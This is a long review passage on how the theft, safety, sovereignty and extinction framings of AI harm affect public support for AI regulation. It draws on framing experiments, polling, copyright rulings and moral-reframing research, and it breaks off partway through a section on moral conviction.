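# How theft, safety, sovereignty and extinction arguments affect public support for AI regulation

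## The four arguments and how their effects are measured

As governments write rules for artificial intelligence (AI), many groups are pressing for stricter ones, including novelists, parents, trade unions and some of the researchers who build the technology. These groups often want overlapping laws, but they describe the harm in four different ways: as theft of people's work, as a danger to people who use AI products, as a loss of national control, and as a threat to human survival. Researchers study whether the choice of description changes what the public or a legislature will support, mainly through surveys and through experiments that grew out of political science and psychology.

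### What a frame is

A frame is a way of describing an issue that makes some considerations stand out over others. Brugman (2025) distinguishes two kinds in *Equivalence and emphasis frames*. An equivalence frame rewords a single fact, as when "two-thirds of voters favour the law" becomes "one-third of voters oppose it". An emphasis frame stresses a different side of the issue, as when one politician describes homelessness as a wrong done to children and another discusses the cost of emergency shelters. About nine in ten frames tested in experiments are emphasis frames, as are all four arguments about AI.

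Someone who reads that companies trained their systems on copied novels may never have heard it before. If that reader then backs a licensing law, a simple experiment cannot show whether the new fact or the emphasis on theft was the cause. Brugman reports that some scholars would drop emphasis frames from research altogether, because their effects are hard to tell apart from the effect of merely bringing a topic to mind. Others reply that politicians seldom confine themselves to rewording, and that even rewording carries information, since a speaker who chooses "two-thirds in favour" hints at a personal view. The problem matters a good deal to anyone who wants to know why an argument worked, but hardly at all to campaigners, who deliver the fact and the emphasis together.

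### The four frames

The theft claim concerns the material used to train AI systems. Developers train a chatbot or an image generator by running enormous collections of text or images through a program and repeatedly adjusting the numbers inside it until it predicts the next word or reconstructs a picture well. Much of that material came from books, news sites and artists' web pages, and in many cases the developers did not ask or pay the people who made it.

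A plain sentence for each frame:

- Theft frame (also called the property frame): "AI companies took millions of books without asking the authors or paying them."
- Safety frame: "Companies are selling chatbots to children that nobody has properly tested."
- Sovereignty frame: "Our hospitals and our army should not depend on AI that another country controls."
- Existential frame: "AI could escape human control and wipe us out."

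Opponents respond with counter-frames, which describe the same issue in an opposing way. The usual reply to the theft frame is that AI learns from books as people do. Both sides can use the sovereignty frame, since fear of falling behind foreign rivals is also a common argument against regulation.

Dividing the arguments into four types is convenient but coarse. Stone (2026), in *Narrative Frames*, sorted 685 metaphors into 49 types for analysing AI policy debates, partly because earlier studies had defined their categories inconsistently. The four types are still useful because each points towards a different remedy. Theft suggests consent and payment, danger to users suggests testing or age limits, dependence on foreigners suggests domestic suppliers, and extinction suggests limits on the most powerful systems. "Support for AI regulation" therefore covers several different policies, and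 an experimenter who asks only about safety testing will probably understate the effect of the theft argument.

### How a framing experiment works

Researchers recruit a sample, and a computer assigns each participant at random to one of two groups. The treated group reads the frame. The control group reads nothing, or a text on some unrelated subject. Everyone then answers the same question, and the framing effect is the difference between the averages:

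framing effect = mean answer of the treated group − mean answer of the control group

Random assignment matters because, with enough people, it makes the two groups alike in party, age and prior opinion, so the text is the only systematic difference between them. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey without random assignment, in which the audience at a Harvard University talk on extinction risk raised their median estimate of the risk from 50% to 70%. But these people had chosen to attend, and there was no randomly formed group that heard something else. Some of them may also have given the answer they thought was expected.

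Here is an invented example, in which none of the numbers comes from a real study. Researchers recruit 2,000 adults. Half of them read the theft sentence above and half read nothing, and then all of them say whether they support a law that makes AI companies buy licences for the work they use. In the control group 60% support it, and in the treated group 65% do. The framing effect is 65 − 60 = 5 percentage points. Chance alone would make two groups of 1,000 differ a little, so the researchers calculate a margin of error at the usual 95% level of confidence:

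1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 / 1,000 + 0.65 × 0.35 / 1,000) ≈ 0.042, or about 4 points

The data are thus compatible with a true effect of anywhere from about 1 point to about 9.

Now suppose that the sample contains 700 Republicans and 700 Democrats, and that the effect is 8 points among Republicans and 2 among Democrats. Each party has 350 people in each group, so the margin of error is about 7 points for each party's effect and about 10 for the gap between the parties. The 6-point gap could easily be due to chance, so it is weak evidence that the frame works only on Republicans. The researchers would need roughly three times as many people for a gap of that size to exceed the margin of error. Many claims that an argument unites or divides the parties rest on samples too small to support them.

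Real surveys are less precise than this formula implies, because pollsters weight responses to match the population. AP-NORC (2026), a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, interviewed 2,140 adults in September 2026. The formula gives a margin of about 2.1 points for that sample, but the published margin was 2.9, and the margins were 4.3 for Democrats, 4.7 for Republicans and 6.6 for independents. ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos (2026) put a question to only half of its sample in October, which raised the margin from 2 points to 2.8. A comparison between two such halves would have a margin of about 4.

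The choice of control group also affects the size of the result. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built an AI system that helps people write a story about their own lives after a policy failure, such as a cut in science funding that delays a medical appointment, and measured how close the risk felt. The system raised closeness by 0.36 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around their average) compared with reading an expert-written story on the same subject, and by 0.80 compared with using the system to write about something unrelated. The first figure is the gain over a rival message and the second is the gain over no message on the subject, so readers who compare effects across studies of AI frames need to know which kind of control group each study used.

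Outside the laboratory, people hear both sides of an argument. *Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner, 2022) pooled 138 framing experiments on political subjects and found medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions, but negligible effects on behaviour. The effects were small in the more realistic studies, where frames competed. Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) suggest that one reason a frame can fail is that people can reframe an issue for themselves. An experiment on the theft frame that leaves out the counter-frame therefore probably overstates what a campaign would achieve against organised opposition.

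### From liking a message to acting on it

Studies of persuasion record very different outcomes. From the least demanding to the most, they are:

1. Finding a message persuasive. ("How convincing was that statement?")
2. Agreeing with a claim. ("AI companies stole from writers.")
3. Supporting a rule. ("The law should require companies to get permission first.")
4. Being willing to act. ("Would you sign a petition for such a law?")
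5. Acting, for instance by signing one.

Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) warn in *What Does the Public Think About AI?* that what people think about AI, how they feel about it and what they do about it may not match. They examined a database of about 1,800 survey questions from 218 studies, and the vast majority of the questions concern what people think.

Political consultants rely heavily on the least demanding outcome, people's ratings of the message itself. In a dial test, for example, people continuously rate a message as it plays, usually from 0 to 100. Someone who already wants a licensing law may turn the dial to 90 for the theft message without changing their view of the law. A high rating may therefore show only that the audience already agreed.

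Dillard, Weber and Vail (2007), in *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, combined 40 results and found a correlation of .41 between how effective people thought a message was and their attitude after it. They took this as support for using ratings to choose messages. But that correlation is across people, and a campaigner needs to compare messages. Adding a second message to the invented experiment shows the difference. Message A scores 80 out of 100 for persuasiveness and leaves support for the law at 60%, the same as in the control group. Message B scores 65 and lifts support to 65%. Among the readers of either message, those who support the law give higher ratings, so the correlation across people is positive, yet a campaigner who relied on ratings would choose Message A, which has no effect on support.

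Making a risk feel closer does not automatically raise support for policy to address it. Ashkinaze and colleagues ran their experiment on two subjects, science funding and the security of satellites against cyberattack, and their system made both risks feel closer by nearly the same amount. Compared with people who wrote about something unrelated, policy support rose by 0.67 standard deviations on satellites but by only 0.10 on science funding, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

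The best evidence on how persuasion affects action comes from *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), which reports two randomised experiments with 14,779 adults in Britain. Participants talked for about seven minutes with an AI model that tried to persuade them to sign a real petition, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. The researchers counted a signature only if the participant went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, and submitted the form. The conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. The strategies that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Conversations built on facts about the issue did well at changing opinions. In the second experiment they ranked last of eight strategies for signatures,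 though they still raised signing by 16.2 points.

By contrast, *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* compares effects from 317 studies of 22 kinds of message variation and finds that the relative effectiveness of messages was very similar whether researchers measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because Hackenburg and colleagues had only 15 versions to compare in their first experiment and 8 in their second, and correlations from so few points are very imprecise. The first correlation, 0.05, is compatible with a true value anywhere between about −0.5 and +0.5. All eight strategies also produced similar numbers of signatures, which left little variation for opinion change to predict. A measured change in support is probably a fair but imperfect guide to which message will move people to act, and a much better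 one than a persuasiveness rating taken without a control group.

In the petition experiments, opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported it.

### Little room to move, and low priority

Most people already favour regulating AI, which limits how much any frame can raise support. In a September 2026 poll by Quinnipiac University, cited in EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026), 86% of American adults supported independent safety standards for AI even if these slowed development. No frame can add more than 14 points to that figure. If a frame wins over a quarter of the people not yet in favour, it raises support by 12.5 points when half the public starts in favour, but by only 3.5 points when 86% do. An experiment with 1,000 people in each group can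 barely distinguish a 3.5-point effect from chance, because its margin of error is about 3 points. A small or null effect on support for AI regulation is therefore weak evidence that a frame is unpersuasive.

High baseline support also makes it hard to rank the arguments by polling. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), about eight in ten adults want the government to prioritise protecting workers, and about eight in ten want it to prioritise keeping AI under human control. Support is also high outside the United States. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries, and even the less popular regulatory options scored above the midpoint of a seven-point scale.

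Researchers have some ways around ceiling effects. Ashkinaze and colleagues switched to sliders running from 0 to 100 for their satellite study to reduce these effects, so the larger change in attitudes there may be partly due to the new scale as well as the subject. Lundgren and Tallberg used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between policy packages whose features vary at random. Because respondents have to choose one package, the experiment can detect a preference even among people who like both. Respondents chose packages that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than packages that put innovation first.

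The second obstacle is salience, meaning how important people think an issue is compared with others. A legislator who ignores a majority of 86% risks little if hardly anyone in that majority bases their vote on the issue. In an AP-NORC poll from October 2026, which EconoTimes also cites, 35% of adults counted AI among the most important issues in their vote, against 85% for the economy. On a stricter measure after the November elections, AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1%, according to Brent Buchanan, who heads the Republican polling firm Cygnal and is quoted in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026). Yet when Buchanan asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents placed AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug makers.

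A frame could make people care more about the issue without changing their support, and an experimenter who asks only about support would record that as a failure. Salience also depends on how the question reaches voters. On the day of the same elections, the side opposed to development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests on building data centres. A ballot measure presents every voter with a single subject, which does not have to compete with the cost of living.

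## Whether people see AI training as theft

The argument that AI training is theft relies on a word many people would not use for copying. Theft usually leaves the owner without the thing stolen, whereas a novelist whose book is copied still has the book and loses at most some of the sales, control or credit that would have come with it. AI developers can therefore answer the accusation just by disputing the word "theft". How well this works depends on how people judge copying, which psychologists and legal scholars were studying long before chatbots existed.

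### Theft and infringement in American law

The leading American case concerned bootleg Elvis Presley records. In the late 1970s, Paul Dowling and a partner began pressing albums of unreleased Presley recordings, including studio outtakes and concert tapes, without paying the owners of the songs. Prosecutors charged Dowling with copyright infringement and with moving stolen goods across state lines. In *Dowling v. United States* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the stolen-goods charges by a vote of six to three.

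The majority began with the statute, which covered goods "stolen, converted or taken by fraud". Nobody claimed that Dowling had stolen the vinyl, but the government argued that the unlicensed songs made the records stolen. The majority replied that a copyright, unlike an ordinary possession, is a set of limited rights, and that the law already lets other people use a work in some ways without the owner's consent. An infringer trespasses on those rights but does not take control of them or wholly deprive the owner of their use. The majority concluded that infringement "does not easily equate with theft".

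The ruling is less favorable to copiers than that phrase suggests. Dowling did not appeal his convictions for copyright infringement, which is itself a crime. The majority read a criminal statute narrowly, as American courts usually do, and accepted that people may loosely link infringement with wrongful taking. Three justices dissented, and the appeals court had seen no difference between a copyright owner's interest and any other property. Campaigners who call infringement theft are therefore using the word in its everyday sense, and citing *Dowling* against them shows only that the law has a different name for the wrong.

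### The dispute over training

Critics complain that AI companies used people's work without asking, crediting or paying them, then sold a product that competes with them. Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues (2026), in *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in*, focus on the missing consent. They work for Sony AI, whose parent company owns large music and film catalogues, so they are not neutral. They argue that developers treat anything they can reach online as available unless the owner opts out, and that opting out rarely works. A website can carry a file asking automated collectors to stay away, but some collectors ignore it. One large training set of images and captions contained hundreds of millions of items with copyright or do-not-collect notices. An illustrator cannot find every copy of a drawing on other people's sites, and cannot withdraw it once a model has learned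 from it.

Developers first argue that learning is not copying. They say that a trained model does not store books as a library does, and that a person who reads a hundred detective novels and then writes one owes the authors nothing. Copyright protects a work's particular expression but generally not its ideas or style, so an image in the style of a famous animation studio usually does not infringe. The argument's weak point is that companies must make copies to train a model, and models sometimes reproduce passages of their training text.

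The second defence is fair use, an American doctrine that allows some copying without the copyright holder's permission. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the market for the original. The complaint about competition gets its legal force from the last factor.

American trial judges disagreed in 2025 about how much competition from AI-generated books should count against a claim of fair use. In June Judge William Alsup ruled, in a case authors brought against Anthropic, that training on their books was fair use. He compared their fear of competition to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce rival books. He ruled that fair use did not cover the millions of books that Anthropic had downloaded from pirate sites to keep in a library, and he called those downloads "theft". In September the company agreed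 to settle for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly half a million books.

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria decided a similar case in favour of Meta, but only because the writers suing the company had offered too little evidence of damage to their market. He rejected Alsup's comparison with schoolchildren, since no child can produce countless competing works, and he expected many developers to need permission to train on copyrighted work. In February, Judge Stephanos Bibas had rejected a fair use defence from Ross Intelligence, which had used a legal publisher's summaries to build a competing research tool.

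European courts disagreed about whether a model contains copies. In November 2025 the High Court in London held that an image generator that stores no copies of its training pictures is not itself an infringing copy. A week later a Munich court held that OpenAI had infringed copyright because its models had memorised song lyrics. Both were first-instance decisions, open to appeal. In April 2026 Hutiri and colleagues still described copyright protection against AI as uncertain and litigation as the main way for rights holders to assert control.

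The word "theft" has some judicial support, but Alsup applied it to downloading pirated books, not to training.

### What people object to when they object to copying

The public judges copying differently from the courts. Mandel, Fast and Olson (2016), in *Intellectual Property Law's Plagiarism Fallacy*, first asked 50 American adults whether copying someone else's creative product is acceptable, and why. Of these, 78% said it was not. The same share gave a moral reason, and only 6% mentioned the law. Some called copying theft, but they meant taking credit for someone else's work. One typical answer was "Copying someone else's work and taking credit for it is theft".

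Mandel and colleagues gave 116 people four possible reasons for having intellectual property law. The largest group, 37%, put preventing plagiarism first, followed by encouraging creative work (26%), a natural right to the fruits of one's labour (26%) and protecting self-expression (11%). The researchers call the first view the "plagiarism fallacy", because American law gives creators almost no right to be credited.

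In their third and largest study, 443 participants read short stories about one person copying another's book, song, painting, medicine, electronics or software. On a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 6 (definitely), half rated whether the copying should be allowed, and half rated whether they thought the law allowed it. Participants then rated the same act again, with one circumstance changed each time.

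| Circumstance | Mean rating (1 to 6) |
|---|---|
| None added | 3.62 |
| Copier makes no money | 4.13 |
| Copier credits the creator | 4.24 |
| Copying is for education | 4.31 |
| Creator gave permission | 5.36 |

Mandel and colleagues stress that 62% would allow copying as long as the copier gave credit. But giving credit made about as much difference as not profiting, and getting permission made far more difference than either. In the first study, too, when people explained what makes copying wrong, 40% mentioned money gained or lost and 28% mentioned missing credit. The data support the view that people dislike plagiarism, but don't show that it is their main objection. The size of the permission effect suggests that being asked matters more to them.

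A company that scraped novels without permission or credit to train a commercial chatbot would have very few of these excuses. The counterargument that "AI learns from books as people do" may appeal to people's tolerance for educational use, though none of these participants judged a case where the learner was a machine.

The same study also gives the counter-frame some support. For books, 93% would let someone reuse an idea, but only 20% would let someone reuse part of the text. Fewer than 40 people, on average, rated each such combination, so either figure could be well off. Most listeners may see nothing wrong with training if they accept that a model absorbs ideas, but most will object if they hear that it copied the text. Both sides therefore probably have more to gain from winning the factual dispute about what a model takes than from winning the dispute over the word "theft".

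The participants came from an online work platform, and 57% of those in the third study were liberal and 18% conservative. This matters less because *Intuitive intellectual property law* (Fast, Olson and Mandel, 2017) repeated the main findings with a nationally representative sample. An earlier paper, *Experimental Investigations on the Basis for Intellectual Property Rights* (Fast, Olson and Mandel, 2016), comes closer to a framing experiment. It gave people different reasons for having intellectual property rights and found that the reason they read could change how much protection they supported.

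### Why credit behaves like property

Copying a poem leaves the poet with the original, but when a plagiarist is praised for it, the poet goes without that praise. Darcy, Karabegovic and Mercier (2026), in *The Property in Intellectual Property*, argue that this difference explains why people forgive illegal downloads and condemn some legal acts. In their first experiment, 657 Americans read about two plagiarists and chose the worse one. In each pair, one plagiarist received more undeserved credit, for instance by impressing six friends instead of one, and between 60% and 72% of participants chose that plagiarist.

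In the second experiment, 1,355 people each judged one act. Stealing a coworker's unwritten plot, which the researchers classed as legal, was unacceptable to 94% of those asked about it, and stealing the finished story, which is illegal, was unacceptable to 95%. Only 4% found fan fiction that credits the original author unacceptable, although the researchers classed it as illegal. Passing off an AI-written story as one's own was unacceptable to 86%.

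These cases differed in more than credit. The fan fiction writer in the published example made no money from the story, so the results cannot separate a concern for credit from a dislike of profiting from other people's work. The AI example also blames the user. The company that trained the model does not claim to have written the novels it used, so a reader who thinks of plagiarism as lying about authorship may not consider training plagiarism.

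The theft argument fits AI training best on the question of consent. *Not All Authors Are Equal* (Brake, Lee and Friedman, 2026) reports five experiments with 1,705 people about Emma, who enters a poetry contest with a poem she did not write. On a scale of immorality from 1 to 7, participants rated her entry 6.18 when she took the poem from a little-known blog, 5.65 when a friend wrote it for her and 5.67 when ChatGPT did. Later experiments varied permission separately. Participants condemned Emma more when the friend or the blogger had refused, but a refusal from ChatGPT made no such difference. When every source had agreed, the gaps between sources disappeared. Permission did not excuse Emma, because her entry was still dishonest, but it removed the additional wrong done to a human author, which is close to what writers allege against AI companies.

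### The record of anti-piracy messages

The film and music industries spent years telling the public that copying is stealing. A well-known 2004 advertisement began "You wouldn't steal a car". Darcy and colleagues cite 2013 figures in which 78% of Americans considered infringing physical property a serious offence, but only 40% thought the same of intellectual property. The campaigns may have narrowed this gap, but the public had not generally accepted that copying is stealing.

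Comparing film piracy to stealing a car was perhaps a poor choice. Krawczyk, Tyrowicz and Hardy (2020), in *Online and physical appropriation*, used a vignette experiment, in which people judge short invented cases whose details vary, to find out how people distinguish online piracy from ordinary theft. People judged by much the same rules online and offline, and the victim's actual loss weighed heavily, above all the loss of a physical object. The comparison with a car therefore draws attention to the fact that copying a film takes no physical object from its owner. An earlier vignette study, Krawczyk, Tyrowicz and colleagues (2015), in *“Piracy is not theft!” Is it just students who think so?*, found that students and other people distinguish piracy from theft by the same rules.

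Harsh messages can also backfire. Whitman, Murad and Cox tested three messages copied word for word from real anti-piracy campaigns, two threatening and one educational. The Next Web's *Anti-piracy campaigns encourage piracy in men* (2024) reports that, among 962 participants, the threatening messages cut women's intention to pirate by 52% but raised men's by 18%. The educational message had no effect on either sex, and the threats increased piracy intentions most among people who already approved of piracy, according to *Study finds anti-piracy messages backfire, especially for men* (2024). Whitman attributes the increase to reactance, the urge to do the opposite when one's freedom seems under threat. Earlier researchers disagreed, some favouring threats and others appeals to people's better nature. In a study of sports broadcast sharing, Kukla-Gryz, Hardy and colleagues found that telling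 people what the law allows brought their ethics closer to the law than telling them what it forbids.

The threatening messages were aimed at the people doing the copying, whereas the theft argument about AI is aimed at companies. Most people who hear it have no habit of their own to defend, so reactance seems less likely. Heavy users of chatbots and image generators are an exception, because they may feel accused themselves. The Krawczyk finding about loss applies more directly to AI. An author who can point to lost commissions has a better answer to "you still have your book" than one who relies on the word "stolen".

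### Who should own the results, and who should profit

For *Public Opinions About Copyright for AI-Generated Art*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Redmiles (2025) ran an art competition with 432 participants. Some made images with an AI model, some judged them and some did both. The ten best submissions won a monetary reward and a place in an online exhibition. Participants then said who counted as the author of an image and who should have the right to display and copy it. They most often named the person who had used the model and the artists whose work had trained it, and were less likely to name the company that built the model or the model itself.

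This is good evidence that ordinary people think the artists behind the training data have a claim, but weaker evidence that they see a theft, because a collaborator could claim a share in the result as well as a victim could. The answers about rights were also hypothetical. Participants did not favour themselves when naming who should hold the rights to their own images, but they rated those images much more generously when the ratings decided who won the money. Support for sharing rights with artists might likewise shrink if people had to give something up for it.

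Artists are less united on payment than the theft argument implies. Lovato, Zimmerman and colleagues (2024) surveyed 459 self-identified artists for *Foregrounding Artist Opinions*. About 62% agreed that AI models threaten art workers, 45% agreed that the models are a positive development in art, and 22% agreed with both. When asked who should own AI art derived from artists' work, 41% favoured the original artists and 39% favoured the user.

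51% said they did not need compensation but cared who was profiting from their work. The most common single answer, at 23%, was that the artist did not need to profit but did not want for-profit companies to profit either. Respondents agreed most on disclosure, with 80% wanting developers to be required to say in detail which art they had used. The survey combined a convenience sample with a commercial panel and included anyone who called themselves an artist. Hobbyists may find it easier to go without payment than illustrators who live on commissions, so the 51% should not be taken to represent professionals.

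Many of these artists would apparently let a university or a hobbyist train on their work for free, but would refuse a company that offered to pay. "Theft" is an awkward name for their objection, because victims of theft usually want their property back, or its price, and do not much care whether the thief was a business. The artists' objection is closer to exploitation, along with missing credit and secrecy.

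The policies people support depend on what they object to. A licensing law would satisfy people who think a company took something and should pay for it. It would do little for artists who don't want any company to profit from their work, and a right to refuse would matter more to them than a fee. A disclosure rule has the widest support among the artists surveyed, and people can favour it without calling AI training theft.

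## What research on moral arguments in politics predicts

Calling AI training theft is a moral argument. Psychologists have tested moral arguments on pollution, health care, same-sex marriage and many other subjects, so there is some basis for guessing how each of the four frames will affect support for AI regulation. The early experiments looked very encouraging for campaigners, but larger and stricter tests have since found smaller effects. One set of experiments also suggests that moral arguments can make people less willing to bargain.

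### Moral reframing

Moral reframing means arguing for a policy from the moral values of the audience rather than those of its usual supporters. Most research on it starts from moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into five groups: care for others, fairness, loyalty to one's group, respect for authority, and purity. In surveys, American liberals give more weight than conservatives to care and fairness, and less to loyalty, authority and purity. A conservative who is unmoved by appeals to care for the planet might therefore respond to an argument based on purity, such as keeping the planet clean.

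Feinberg and Willer (2013), in *The moral roots of environmental attitudes*, tested this. They recruited 308 American adults through online classified advertisements and randomly assigned each to read one of three texts. One group read about the destruction of nature and the need to care for it, beside photographs of tree stumps and a barren coral reef. Another read about contamination and the need to clean it up, beside photographs of a garbage-filled forest and a person drinking dirty water. The control group read a history of neckties. Everyone then answered questions about the environment, including whether they would support laws to protect it.

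Among the more conservative participants, support for environmental laws was 0.56 points higher after the purity text than after the harm text. Liberals answered much the same whichever text they read, and in the purity group the gap between liberals and conservatives was too small to distinguish from zero. Conservatives' support was only 0.29 points higher after the purity text than after the text about neckties, and a difference that large would turn up by chance about 7 times in 100. Nearly half of the 0.56-point difference came from conservatives scoring lower after the harm text than after the necktie text, although Feinberg and Willer treat the harm text as having had no effect.

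*From Gulf to Bridge* (Feinberg and Willer, 2015) extended the method to four more topics, with between 258 and 306 people in each experiment. Conservatives read arguments that uninsured people spread disease, or that same-sex couples are proud and patriotic Americans. Liberals read arguments that the armed forces help poor people escape inequality, or that making English the official language would protect immigrants from discrimination. The table shows the gain in support among each text's intended audience in these experiments, on five-point scales. A dash means the experiment did not include that comparison.

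| Policy | Audience | Value in the reframed text | Gain over the usual moral argument | Gain over an unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental laws | Conservatives | Purity | 0.56 | 0.29 |
| Obama's health care law | Conservatives | Purity | 0.38 | – |
| High military spending | Liberals | Fairness | 0.52 | – |
| Same-sex marriage | Conservatives | Loyalty | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| English as official language | Liberals | Fairness | – | 0.42 |

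Half a point is an eighth of the distance from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", which is a large shift for one short article. But samples of this size give imprecise estimates. The estimated gain of 0.52 points for same-sex marriage is compatible with a true gain between 0.02 and 1.02.

The figures for "conservatives" are statistical estimates for someone one standard deviation to the right of the sample's average, and the samples leaned left. In the environmental experiment, that meant a score of about 4.4 on a scale from 1 (extremely liberal) to 7 (extremely conservative), just past the midpoint. The results are therefore better evidence about people slightly right of centre than about committed conservatives.

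Campaigners seldom adapt their arguments to their audience's values without prompting. When Feinberg and Willer offered a prize for arguments that would win conservatives over to same-sex marriage, 74% of the liberals who wrote one appealed to liberal values and only 9% to conservative ones. Some (34%) wrote something that contradicted conservative values. Similarly, only 8% of conservatives writing to liberals about making English the official language appealed to liberal values. A novelist or a safety researcher writing about AI will probably make the same mistake.

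In their review *Moral reframing*, Feinberg and Willer (2019) suggest that the technique may work because the audience recognises its own values in the argument, finds the text easier to follow, or thinks the author belongs to its own group. The review also covers attacks on candidates. In *Morally Reframed Arguments Can Affect Support for Political Candidates*, Voelkel and Feinberg gave participants messages against Donald Trump during the 2016 campaign. Conservatives supported Trump less after reading that he had dodged the Vietnam draft than after reading that he discriminated against minorities.

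Feinberg and Willer split fairness into equality, which matters more to liberals, and proportionality, the idea that people should get what they have earned, which matters more to conservatives. In one experiment they cite on charitable giving, liberals gave more after an appeal to equality, and conservatives responded better to proportionality. A campaigner can appeal to equality by describing the theft as rich companies exploiting struggling artists, or to proportionality by describing it as companies refusing to pay for work they used. Feinberg and Willer also think that conservatives respond to loyalty mainly when the group is the nation, which is the kind of loyalty the sovereignty argument relies on.

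### Replications and large comparative tests

Later attempts to repeat these experiments under stricter rules have mostly failed to narrow the political gap. In *Do Environmental Messages Emphasising Binding Morals Promote Conservatives’ Pro-Environmentalism?*, Kim, Hammond and Milfont (2023) registered their plan in advance and gave 705 American adults either an environmental message built on loyalty, authority or purity, or one with no such appeal. None of the moral messages brought conservatives closer to liberals, although between 64% and 70% of readers in a pilot study had picked out the intended value. The experiment measured intentions to conserve and willingness to receive more information, so it leaves open whether the messages would have changed support for a law.

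Wolsko and colleagues (2016), in *Red, white, and blue enough to be green*, reported that patriotic language reduced the political divide over the environment. Voit, Twardawski and Fischer (2026), in *The limits of moral framing in promoting pro-environmentalism*, repeated the work in two studies and found that appeals to conservative values did not bridge the divide in either attitudes or intentions.

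In a megastudy, researchers test many messages at once on one very large sample, so that every message faces the same control group and the same questions. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026) tested the ten most-cited strategies for talking about climate change on 13,544 Americans. A journal reviewed the plan before the data came in, which makes it hard to publish only the flattering results. Six of the strategies changed several attitudes, by 1 to 4 percentage points, and none increased donations to environmental groups.

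Reinhart and Pobis (2026) report in *How to Talk About Climate Change Across Political Divides* that telling people that climate scientists agree had the strongest effect on belief in warming. The purity message was also among the more effective ones, according to ScienceUpFirst's summary of the megastudy. Robb Willer, who helped invent moral reframing and took part in the megastudy, told Reinhart and Pobis that he was open to finding that psychological techniques don't help change opinion on climate change.

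A purity appeal was also among the most effective of the 17 interventions compared in a second megastudy, *A megastudy of behavioral interventions to catalyze public, political, and financial climate advocacy* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026), which had 31,324 participants. The appeal, written by Feinberg, Willer and a colleague, called for protecting the purity of America's landscapes.

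Voelkel and colleagues found that their messages worked about equally well in both parties. Such messages raise support in a megastudy but leave the political gap unchanged, so the two sets of results can both be right. If an argument persuaded people by matching one side's values, we would expect it to work better on that side. The purity text may therefore work because it is a good text rather than because it matches one side's values.

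### Persuasion in parallel

*Persuasion in Parallel* (2022), by the political scientist Alexander Coppock, draws on many randomised survey experiments and concludes that people on both sides of an issue tend to move towards an argument they read, by similar small amounts. In a hypothetical example, a message about AI licensing raises support from 70% to 74% among Democrats and from 50% to 54% among Republicans, leaving the two groups still 20 points apart. On this view, a campaigner gains little by writing a separate message for each party, and need not worry much that an argument that appeals to one party will drive the other away.

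The experiments on moral reframing seem to contradict this because the untargeted group usually did not move, but that group already agreed. In the same-sex marriage experiment, liberals' average support was 4.54 out of 5, and Feinberg and Willer think a ceiling effect is the most likely explanation for the lack of movement. When one side's support has no room to rise, an argument that would persuade everyone appears to work only on the other side.

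Ceiling effects do not explain all the results. Liberals in that experiment supported same-sex marriage 0.44 points less after the patriotic text than after the fairness text, though the range of plausible values ran almost down to zero. Field results are also less uniform than survey results. In a study that Feinberg and Willer cite, door-to-door canvassers for abortion rights persuaded people if they first asked residents about their values and then argued from the value they had heard. A leaflet for Republicans cannot be tailored to each reader in this way.

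For most messages that reach millions of people, Coppock's finding and the climate megastudy are probably a better guide than the early reframing experiments. They cover far more people, and researchers wrote the megastudy's plan before seeing the results. The safest starting assumption about AI is therefore that any of the four frames will move both parties in the same direction by a few points. The experiments on AI and the parties test that assumption and give some evidence on how long the effects last.

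### Moral arguments that persuade and harden

A campaigner might still choose a moral argument because it persuades people as well as any other. In *Moral frames are persuasive and moralize attitudes*, Kodapanakkal, Brandt and colleagues (2022) investigated whether moral arguments also have a drawback. They suspected that these arguments cause moralisation, in which a person comes to see a preference as a matter of right and wrong. People with moralised views tend to be hard to persuade and unwilling to compromise.

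Their three experiments covered two technologies, crime surveillance and hiring algorithms (software that helps companies choose among job applicants). The participants were Americans from an online panel. The control group read a neutral description, and the others read a text arguing against the technology, either on moral grounds (it was harmful, biased or an intrusion on their freedom) or on non-moral grounds (it was expensive and inefficient).

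In the first two experiments, 2,151 and 1,590 people gave their views, then a week later read one of the texts and gave their views again. In the third, 1,015 people read a text and gave their views once. Participants rated their support for the technology and how far their position reflected their core moral beliefs and sense of right and wrong.

Moral and non-moral texts persuaded people about equally well. Compared with the control group, readers of either became more opposed to the technology by between 0.42 and 0.78 standard deviations. The two kinds of text had opposite effects on moral conviction:

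| Text | Experiment 1 (surveillance) | Experiment 2 (hiring) | Experiment 3 (hiring) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral, about harm or unfairness | +0.24 | +0.22 | +0.55 |
| Moral, about liberty | +0.16 | – | – |
| Non-moral, about cost | −0.10 | −0.15 | −0.20 |

These numbers are differences from the control group, measured in standard deviations. All are statistically reliable except the −0.10, which could be due to chance. The analyses in the first experiment were exploratory, but Kodapanakkal and colleagues registered their predictions before running the other two, and the results of both matched the predictions.

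Only the third experiment measured willingness to compromise, and it did so in three ways. Participants considered two candidates for mayor who both shared their view of the algorithm. One would vote against any proposal that departed from that view, and the other would make concessions to gain something elsewhere. Participants then judged two managers who differed in the same way.

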